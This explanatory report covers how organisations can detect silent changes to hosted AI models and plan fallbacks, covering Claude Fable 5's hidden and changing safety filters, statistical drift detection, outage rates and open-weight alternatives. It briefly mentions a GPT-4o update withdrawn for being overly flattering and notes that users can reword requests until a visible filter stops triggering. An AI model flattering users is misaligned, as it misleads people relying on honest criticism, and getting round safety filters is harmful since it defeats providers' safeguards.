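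Besides moving their aliases, companies sometimes redirect requests for a specific version, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Together AI listed the change in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have seen no error to alert them.

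A router can also override the customer's choice of model. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. The independent researcher Wu (2026) describes this in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* as one of several changes to GPT-4o while it was still in service.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. A company that used the model to criticize draft proposals might have received more praise and fewer objections until the rollback.

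Providers and product makers also add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, to each request. The version of xAI's Grok on the social network X had three incidents in 2025 after somebody changed its system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the incidents to rogue employees and bad updates.

To save money, a host can compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16. This cuts the memory needed for them by three-quarters but can make answers worse. *AgentProv* (2026) lists compressed versions and cheaper substitutes among the models a customer might receive under an advertised name.

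Finally, the computers that run the model can malfunction. Faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse in 2025, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Anthropic later published a postmortem, and Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults went undetected for weeks. A single customer would have had even less chance of spotting them, because most of its requests still worked. If the faults had cut the success rate of affected requests from 90% to 60%, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 85%.

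Anthropic faced similar complaints in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and that developers said it worked worse afterward.

### Fable 5's changing filters

A provider can also add or change safety filters. These are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Claude Fable 5 shows how much a provider can restrict a service this way without altering the main model.

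Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The older Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and users received a notice when this happened. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, but reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

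The announcement did not mention a fourth restriction, which Anthropic described in the system card, its technical report on the model. Fable 5 still answered requests about building highly capable AI, but Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the original card's list of methods: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic could rewrite the request, shift the model's internal calculations or retrain a small part of the model. An engineer who asked for help with a training system might have received a poor answer and concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task.

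After an outcry, Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within two days. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) dates the revision to June 11, a day before the export-control order took the model offline. Requests about frontier AI development would now go to an Opus model, like requests in the other categories. Willison quotes the company's promise that users would see this "every time it happens". Anthropic told Fortune it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

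Anthropic, quoted by the blog thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explained the secrecy by saying that users can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build. The difficulty is real, because someone who sees when a filter triggers can reword a request until it gets through. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any safety filter, and customers could then never tell a deliberate restriction from a fault.

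Even a visible fallback is easy to miss in a company's own software. Anthropic's apps automatically send flagged requests to Opus and show a notice naming the model. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose automatic fallback instead, and the response then records the switch, but a company that never checks the record may not notice it.

Professional testers had trouble telling the models apart too. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded switches to Opus 4.8 separately from the answers, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done each task. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores with Opus 4.8 answering what Fable 5 refused, and another with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5's overall score hardly differed, at 75.14% and 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level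 science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A biology laboratory without a fallback would therefore have lost the model for most of its work, though an accounting firm might never have noticed the filters.

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic wrote that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had reported, but that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the classifier flagged.

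*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restricted in coding and refused basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit the change Anthropic had announced. The biology complaints are weaker evidence of a change, because Fable 5 was already sending most biology questions to Opus 4.8 in June.

Anthropic later relaxed the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August 7 update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The remaining fallbacks went to a newer model, Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released new models in September, it expected some users to see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic may already have lost some business because of the filters.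 Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

At least three times between June and August, Anthropic changed what Fable 5 would answer without changing the model's name. A customer that tested the model only in June had therefore not tested the service it was using in August.

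### How many test tasks are enough?

The most direct way to detect a change is to give the model the same tasks every day and count how many it gets right. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that reruns a full set of test conversations with a company's chatbot daily. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system drafts new instructions for the chatbot and shows them to an operator for approval. By default, PRISM uses GPT-4.1 to judge the conversations, so a change in GPT-4.1 could look like a change in the chatbot.

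Daily tests can sometimes detect a change before the provider announces it. *GardenBench* (2026), a small set of daily tests, recorded a slight fall in the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July 26 to 27, 2026. On July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link, but a slight fall on a small test can easily be chance.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a possible sign of a silent infrastructure change. But one failure is weak evidence of such a change, because a model can write different code each time it receives the same request.

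Standard statistics give the number of tasks needed to separate a real fall from chance. Let *p*₁ be the success rate before the change and *p*₂ the rate after it. The number of tasks needed in each of the two samples is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test detects a real fall of the given size 80% of the time. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives

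*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

The customer therefore needs about 680 results from before the change and 680 from after it. The table shows what smaller samples would miss.

| Tasks in each sample | Chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% | Fall from 90% that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | To 68% |
| 100 | 19% | To 75% |
| 200 | 33% | To 80% |
| 680 | 80% | To 85% |

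A company that compares 100 tasks with 100 earlier ones would miss the fall about four times in five. Finding no significant difference would rule out a collapse, but not an extra 40 mistakes a day at the insurer. Whether those mistakes matter depends on the company's impact tolerance, the most disruption it has decided in advance to accept. The company would need about 3,800 tasks in each sample to detect a fall from 90% to 88%.

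A company that runs fewer tasks, say 100 a day, can pool a week's results to reach 700, though it then learns of the problem a week late. It can also reduce the number it needs by running exactly the same tasks before and after the change and looking only at those whose results differ. If 7.5% of tasks newly fail and 2.5% newly succeed, about 310 tasks are enough to detect the same five-point fall.

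A daily test at 5% significance would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test before acting on it. An overall score can also hide a large fall in one kind of work, as Fable 5's did. A company that wants to detect a five-point fall separately in claims, complaints and contracts needs about 680 tasks for each.

### Detecting a change without grading answers

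Statistical methods can detect that a model has changed without checking whether its answers are right. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and some APIs return the highest of these. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. They averaged these for each token and compared the averages from two periods. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffled the results between the periods many times and repeated the comparison each time. The method works with a meaningless prompt because retraining or compressing a model typically changes all its parameters, which affects its response to any prompt.

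The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to its minimum, so the model should always write the most probable token. For some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are tied for most probable, and the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model always writes the same token.

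To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They later resend these prompts to see whether both answers still appear. If two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model would still give the same one all three times in a quarter of checks, so a single prompt is not enough. With five prompts, all five would give repeated answers in only about one in 1,000 checks.

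The researchers tested these methods on small open-weight models that they had altered by retraining them slightly, removing some parameters or adding random noise. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC differs from the share of changes detected, which also depends on how many false alarms the user accepts. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

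| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Samples of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The first three results come from the 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 paper, which used more models and some smaller changes, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The algebra questions did nearly as well as the token probabilities, and the margins of error overlap. An expense of $332 a year is small for a company that depends on one or two models, but the cheaper methods matter more to an outside group that wants to watch hundreds. One volunteer project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

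Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to monitor 189 models on providers' live services for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. Almost all were in open-weight models that other companies hosted. They found none in 19 OpenAI models, although they would have found about six at the average rate.

No provider confirmed a suspected change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it regularly made changes. The 2026 paper used border inputs and found lasting changes in eight of 53 models over 23 days, including Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model.

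Both methods have limits. Of the models the 2025 team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% returned token probabilities. The border-input study mostly covered cheap models, and its method probably won't work on Anthropic's newest API version, which no longer accepts the settings that control how varied answers are. A filter that triggers only on biology questions wouldn't change the answer to "x", so both methods would probably miss the changes to Fable 5's filters.

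Some other tests look for a particular substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether answers reveal that a host has compressed a model from 16 bits to 4. If the host sends a fraction *ε* of requests to the compressed version, and each answer from it looks suspicious with probability *q*, the chance of missing the substitution falls to *δ* after about ln(1/*δ*) ÷ (*εq*) queries.

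For one small model, *q* was 0.42 with a prompt that had many plausible answers. If one request in ten went to the compressed version, about 72 queries with that prompt would detect this 95% of the time. With a prompt whose answers hardly varied, *q* was 0.06, about the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test was useless.

These tests can also raise false alarms. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller's answers with those from a trusted source, and finds that different settings can make the reseller fail the test even when the model is the same. *AgentProv* reports that an honest provider can fail this kind of test because of its hidden instructions to the model, and proposes comparing which software tools the model chooses to use instead. A customer that gets an alarm from any of these methods still has to run its own tasks to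 find out whether its work has suffered.

### GPT-4o's two removals

Announced retirements are easier to detect but can still remove something the successor lacks. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users protested. According to Wu, OpenAI later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their existing uses and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a second removal, which took effect on February 13.

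Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026, and had a language model sort them by subject. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% argued that no other model could replace it equally well. A post could count under two reasons.

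The study is better evidence of what some users valued than of how many people the retirement harmed. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, and everyone who used the hashtag was already interested in the campaign. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. Wu interprets this as a sign that users doubted any replacement would be satisfactory, but people who had found one may have stopped posting.

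Organizations can learn most from one of the smaller categories. About 11% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned help with work, study or other practical tasks, or ways of collaborating that users had built up with GPT-4o. Their problem was much like that of the Pentagon analysts who had learned Claude's typical mistakes.

### What pinning a snapshot protects against

Customers can avoid some of these changes by pinning a model, which means naming a fixed snapshot in their software instead of an alias. The provider then can't move them to a successor before they have tested it. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped some results in extra data, and that Haiku 3.5 added explanations when told to return only code. Either behavior could break a program that expects a fixed format.

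The monitoring results suggest that pinning works where a developer keeps its promise. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. They did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure in those months, so a customer may need to monitor the same model separately on each platform.

Customers can pin a model version only if the provider publishes a snapshot of it. In March 2025 OpenAI made the GPT-4o version then in ChatGPT available to developers under the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", and said it planned to release a dated snapshot with the same improvements. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the alias in February 2026 without releasing a matching snapshot. The newest GPT-4o snapshot was still from November 2024, so developers who preferred the later version could not pin it.

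A snapshot also keeps only the model constant. Anthropic guarantees that the model behind an ID will not change, but it still changed Fable 5's filters, and a serving fault could still occur. In a product such as ChatGPT, the provider also controls the router and the hidden instructions. A customer can rule out all of these changes only by running the model on its own computers and controlling the filters and settings itself.

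Pinning also postpones the work of adapting to new versions. A customer that keeps one snapshot for two years while the developer releases three successors must handle all the differences at once when the snapshot retires. Anthropic usually gives customers about 60 days to do this. Customers can learn what will break before then by testing each successor on their own tasks as it is released.

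## Fallbacks and how well they hold

Pinning a snapshot helps only while the provider is able and willing to run it; after that, the organization needs a fallback. The fallbacks most like the lost model are the easiest to switch to, but also the most likely to disappear with it. For example, an older Claude model can take over from a newer one within minutes, but both depend on the same company and contract.

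### Five fallbacks compared

The table starts with the fallback most like the lost model. The switching times are rough estimates based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Fallback | Time to switch | What the organization loses | Cost of keeping it ready | Withdrawals it does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same provider | Minutes | The newer model's advantage on hard tasks | Very little | Provider outage, insolvency or account suspension |
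| Rival provider | Minutes after thorough testing; otherwise weeks or months | Familiarity with the old model's mistakes; sometimes features | A second contract, with its own prompts and tests | An order or pause that covers both companies; a fault they share |
| Open-weight model on the organization's own computers | Minutes if it is already running; months to buy and set up hardware | A few months of progress, or more on small hardware | One server to several million dollars | A ban on using the model |
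| Rule-based program | Minutes if it exists; weeks or months to write | Everything the rules do not cover | Regular updates | None that affects only AI |
| People | Hours to reassign; months to hire and train | Speed and volume | Wages and practice | None, but a long one exhausts them |

Switching to an older model from the same provider takes the least work because the account and interface stay the same. Most Fable 5 users could switch to Opus 4.8 in June 2026. A customer can also buy the same model from a reseller, as Windsurf did when Anthropic cut its capacity. This may help when only the developer's own API has failed, but it did not help in June. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that companies using the suspended models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

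A rival provider protects against more kinds of loss. Switching can require only a one-line change on Vercel's gateway, but the Pentagon needed seven months. In a survey published in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half of the developers used both open-weight and closed models. But a developer who uses one model for translation and another for code may not have a tested replacement for either.

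Rule-based programs, such as the hypothetical retailer's menu for delivery questions, can do only what someone foresaw. An organization that still has access to a frontier model can have it write such programs, and they will keep running after the model is withdrawn, as the Ethereum traders' programs did.

Small, specialized models can replace some functions that are too complicated for rules. Lin and colleagues trained a model from scratch to sort search results by relevance, using only a handful of graphics processors for most experiments. It was competitive with similar tools built on other developers' open-weight models. A company with such a tool could still find the right contract if it lost access to frontier models, but an employee would have to read it. The researchers expect early systems to combine small open models with a proprietary frontier model that coordinates the work.

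People are the most independent fallback, though the insurer's 20 employees could settle only 420 of their usual 800 claims a day. Departments may also count on the same people. If support, billing and legal each plan to borrow the same ten employees, the plans work when only one department loses its AI tool, but not when all three do.

### Making the switch

A fallback model is useful only if requests reach it. If an organization has 30 programs that each connect directly to one provider, it has to change all 30 to switch models. If the programs instead send their requests through a gateway, a program that translates requests into the format each provider expects, the organization can change the model for all of them in one place. But the gateway can fail too, so the most important programs need a way to bypass it.

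The software also needs a circuit breaker, a rule for when to stop trying a model that isn't responding. Suppose a program receives 100 requests a minute, waits 30 seconds for each answer and tries three times before using the fallback. During an outage, every customer waits an extra 90 seconds, and about 150 requests are waiting at any moment. The retries also triple the program's traffic to a provider that is trying to recover. With a circuit breaker, the program might send everything to the fallback after five failures in a row, then try the original model once a minute until it responds.

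A rule that switches to a fallback after five failures in a row works poorly in a partial outage. If 20% of requests fail at random, a program that handles 100 a minute would take about 39 minutes on average to reach five failures in a row. A rule that switches when 10% of the last 200 requests have failed would switch within about two minutes. Neither rule detects silent degradation.

Switching back too soon can also be a mistake. OpenAI (2026) reports that during an outage on July 23, 2026, service began to recover at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but a second wave of failures followed and full recovery came only at 2:26 p.m. A program that sent all its traffic back to OpenAI at the first sign of recovery could have failed twice in one day. Sending back a tenth of its requests first would have limited the damage.

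Each alternative also needs its own prompts and tests. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) lists prompts, configurations, login systems and outside APIs among the things a recovery plan must now cover, as well as applications and data. An organization must also decide how to tell whether a restored AI system is fit for use. Comparing a fallback with the usual model takes as many test tasks as detecting a silent update does.

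Fallbacks become less reliable when nobody uses them. A program that worked with Claude in September could fail on the API version of October 21, which rejects three older settings. Some providers also withdraw older models first from customers who have not used them recently. An organization can reduce both risks by sending 1% of its ordinary requests to the fallback every day. It still needs to test the fallback occasionally with all its traffic, because a provider may limit a little-used account to far fewer requests than an emergency would require.

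### How often hosted models fail

The most detailed record of AI outages is the registry that Wu compiled for the study of Ethereum traders. It covers January 1, 2025 to October 28, 2026. Wu identified 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, at 17 companies that train and run their own models. The table shows the hours of disruption at four American providers as a percentage of the 15,984 hours in the period.

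| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838.2 | 2.8 hours | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887.0 | 5.1 hours | 5.5% |
| xAI | 61 | 234.4 | 3.8 hours | 1.5% |
| Google | 37 | 217.7 | 5.9 hours | 1.4% |

Many of the disruptions behind these percentages were partial, affecting one model or a minority of requests, so Claude was not completely unavailable for 5.2% of the time. The totals may count an hour twice if two incidents overlapped, but they leave out disruptions shorter than an hour. The registry depends on what companies and others report. Wu collected 1,529 reports about Anthropic and only 163 about Google, which could mean that Google was more reliable or that it disclosed less.

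User complaints suggest that disruptions became more common in early 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarizes Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million problem reports that Americans submitted to the website Downdetector. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

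This comparison probably exaggerates Claude's problems. Ookla calculated each median over January 2025 to April 2026, and hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in the first months. If Claude's median was 20 reports a day, any day with more than 200 would count, even if growth had made 100 reports normal by 2026. In Wu's registry, OpenAI had slightly more hours of disruption than Anthropic.

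### Does a second provider solve the problem?

If disruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI were independent, we could find how often both happen at once by multiplying their shares:

0.052 × 0.055 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3% of hours

A company that could switch instantly between the two providers would then lose both for about 25 hours a year, compared with about 460 hours of disruption if it used only Anthropic.

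But the two may fail for the same reason. Among the disruptions for which Wu found a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud company that the AI provider depended on. As a pessimistic assumption, suppose that 27% of Anthropic's disrupted hours came from faults that also hit OpenAI. These shared faults would take up 1.4% of all hours. Anthropic's other disruptions would cover 3.8% of hours and OpenAI's 4.1%, and these would still sometimes coincide by chance:

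0.014 + (0.038 × 0.041) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6% of hours

That is about 140 hours a year, more than five times the figure for independent failures but less than a third of the disruption with Anthropic alone.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Wu reports that 95% of companies' status reports give no cause. If the same was true of the 709 disruptions, only about 35 had a stated cause, and the 27% represents about ten of them. A cloud fault may also affect only one of the two providers. For example, Ookla's analysis includes a failure at Amazon's AWS on October 20, 2025 and a separate one at Microsoft's Azure nine days later. But providers can also share problems unrelated to the cloud, such as when customers leaving one provider overload the other.

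Wu does not publish how often Anthropic and OpenAI failed together, but the totals give an upper limit. The disruptions at all 17 companies add up to 2,586.5 hours, and those within the 15,600 hours that Wu used for the trading analysis covered 2,215 separate hours. Their overlap therefore cannot exceed about 370 hours, or 2.4% of the time. The joint rate for Anthropic and OpenAI is probably well below that, because the 370 hours would also include overlaps involving the other 15 companies. Both of the estimates above are possible, but the two providers clearly did not fail together most of the time.

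Unreliable switching can do as much damage as shared faults. If the two providers failed independently but one switch in ten did not work because of an outdated prompt or an expired password, the company would be without a working model for about 0.8% of hours instead of 0.3%. Regular drills would help, but adding a third provider would not if the same neglected gateway had to make the switch.

### September 3, 2026

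On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at once. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' published explanations. OpenAI said a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time until a fix at about 8:17, and that another period of errors followed. Anthropic said an infrastructure problem affected its website, API and Claude Code, and that the impact had ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Grok's outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes.

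OpenAI's outage began after the other two, so a company that relied on ChatGPT and Claude may have had trouble with both for at least 34 minutes. In a status notice, *AI* (2026), Duke University's technology office first warned that ChatGPT, Codex and any software that relied on OpenAI's models might not work, then added that Claude was having problems too.

The companies' explanations do not establish a common cause. SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis fault also affected other companies that used its computers. If one of those companies was a rival AI provider, its models and Grok would have shared a point of failure that customers might not have known about. Xinhua found no public confirmation of such a link. The three outages may have coincided by chance, which is plausible given that two of the companies each have disruptions in more than 5% of hours.

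Google's models might have been a better fallback that morning. eWeek cites Gemini users who reported slow or failed responses, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage. Users switching from the other services could have slowed Gemini, though nobody has published traffic figures that would show this.

The July outage at OpenAI began during routine network maintenance by an infrastructure supplier that OpenAI did not name. The supplier's maintenance system mistakenly included extra devices and removed routes that carried traffic, so requests between OpenAI's own services failed. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region after about 65 minutes. Once the network recovered, the supplier's automatic defenses against malicious floods of traffic started blocking legitimate traffic in other regions. OpenAI has since promised more automatic switching between regions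 and more practice in recovering from regional failures. Any rival that depended on the same network could have failed at the same time.

All these figures concern technical faults, so they do not help estimate how often a government might stop two providers at once. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced models. The Commerce Department could write to both OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict access, even if the companies use different data centers.

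### How far behind are open-weight models?

A downloaded open-weight model protects against outages and orders that affect hosted models, but using one means giving up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time.

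| Best model on December 3, 2026 | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed: Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Open-weight: Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| American open-weight: Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

Most organizations would lose less than these figures suggest, because they do not use the best model for most of their work. In Ramp's data, for example, Fable 5 made up only a small share of businesses' use of Anthropic's models. By December, Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5's score, so an open-weight model might be at least as good as what many of these businesses had been using.

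The lag was 64 days when Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. Other methods give slightly longer lags. Mozilla cites the research group Epoch AI's average of about four months, and estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete.

The gap between fallback and frontier models varies widely by task. Kimi K3 (July 2026) scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional tasks such as writing reports, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The gap was larger on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A web designer might hardly notice the switch, but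 a law firm that searches enormous case files would. Developers ran many of these tests on their own models, so small differences mean little.

Security teams would also have lost a lot by switching to K3. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government evaluation that used 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. The evaluation dates from July, so it does not cover K3.1 Pro.

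### The hardware an open-weight fallback needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than one processor holds. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 processors at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 each. At that price, 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million, before electricity and staff.

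Smaller models are cheaper but weaker. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top on another Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader. An organization that plans to use an open-weight model on one server should therefore test that model rather than rely on the scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

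Running the model is also harder than downloading it. Mozilla's survey found that open-weight models reached live use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named computing costs, 24% maintenance and 23% difficult deployment, while only 17% named poor performance. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has a reason to play down weak performance, but its finding about deployment goes against its interests.

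A company can avoid running its own hardware by using a host, but it then depends on a provider again. DeepSeek, for example, raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Customers running their own copy on their own computers could ignore the increase. Such companies can also use these computers for routine work every day, which spreads the cost and shows that the fallback works, though the routine work would have to wait in an emergency.

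### The political risk of Chinese models

A ban on using Chinese models would affect most of the popular open-weight models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

The United States considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 22 letter asking officials, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, to distinguish between a service that a foreign company operates and downloaded weights that an American company runs itself. A foreign-operated service can send data abroad or stop working on a foreign government's orders, which downloaded weights normally cannot do. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

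The pressure returned on November 20, 2026, when the Republican chairmen of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They also warned that removing the models later would take years. The recommendation is not law, but if it is adopted, a defense contractor whose only fallback is Kimi could lose that fallback just when it needs it. China could also stop its companies from releasing future models, which would leave existing copies usable but increasingly out of date.

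By Raschka's measure, an organization that used Amazon Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would give up about three more months of progress. That may be acceptable to a contractor that cannot risk a ban. Ergo's weights came out only on December 1, so few organizations can have tested it yet.

### Two suppliers and a downloaded model

Woodward and Rogoyski, both of the University of Surrey, recommend combining several of these fallbacks. They want governments to encourage organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, plus an open-weight model. They say each organization should store the weights itself and have enough computing capacity to run them, ideally in its home country. It should regularly practice switching to the open-weight model for security-critical work, and try to negotiate contracts that include notice periods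 and help with migration.

A second provider and a downloaded model protect against different losses. If Anthropic suspends a British bank's account, the bank can use OpenAI. If the US government stops both companies from serving foreigners, the bank can run a model it has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that an organization with both fallbacks could keep operating through a withdrawal like the one in June, though with reduced capability.

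The preference for suppliers in two jurisdictions is the hardest part to follow. An American defense contractor could hardly send its work to a hosted service in China, and many European companies would have privacy concerns about doing so. These organizations have to rely on the downloaded model for the legal independence that a second supplier cannot give them.

The full arrangement is also expensive for small organizations. A company with 20 employees could probably afford a second API account and a model that runs on one server, but not 64 processors. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that small and medium-sized businesses have little control over these problems and would suffer most. Their advice is a sensible inference from what happened in June, but they cite no organization that has tested all of it.

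### Is there room for everyone?

Most plans for switching AI providers assume that the new provider has room for more customers. No public estimate shows how much spare computing capacity the leading providers have, or how much of a rival's workload they could take over if access to that rival were lost.

Suppose three providers of equal size can each handle 100 units of work and are each handling 80. If one fails, its customers bring 80 units to the other two, which have room for only 40, leaving 40 units unserved. The remaining providers could absorb everything only if all three had been running at no more than two-thirds of capacity. They would probably also serve their existing customers first, so a company with an untested backup account might get nothing.

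The evidence suggests that capacity is tight. In 2025, Windsurf could not buy enough Claude capacity from other hosts for all its users, even though it was only one customer and the models were still on sale. Overload accounts for 19% of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry, so providers sometimes run out of capacity even without taking on a rival's customers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI processors and memory chips, which would make it hard to add capacity quickly.

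Companies that host open-weight models could take some of the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They consider the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. But the capacity Fireworks uses to process those tokens is already taken, and a token from a small model takes much less computing power than one from a frontier model.

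The shortage would depend on what had been lost. A fire or power failure at a data center removes computers as well as models. After an order against one model, the provider can still use the computers for something else, as Anthropic could when Fable 5's users moved to Opus 4.8. If the order covered all of a provider's models, the provider's computers would stand idle until it installed a permitted model or rented them to another company. Nobody has published a test of how long that would take. Meanwhile, a customer could count only on capacity that it owned or had reserved. That capacity might handle only a tenth of its requests, and the customer would then have to choose which ones to send there.

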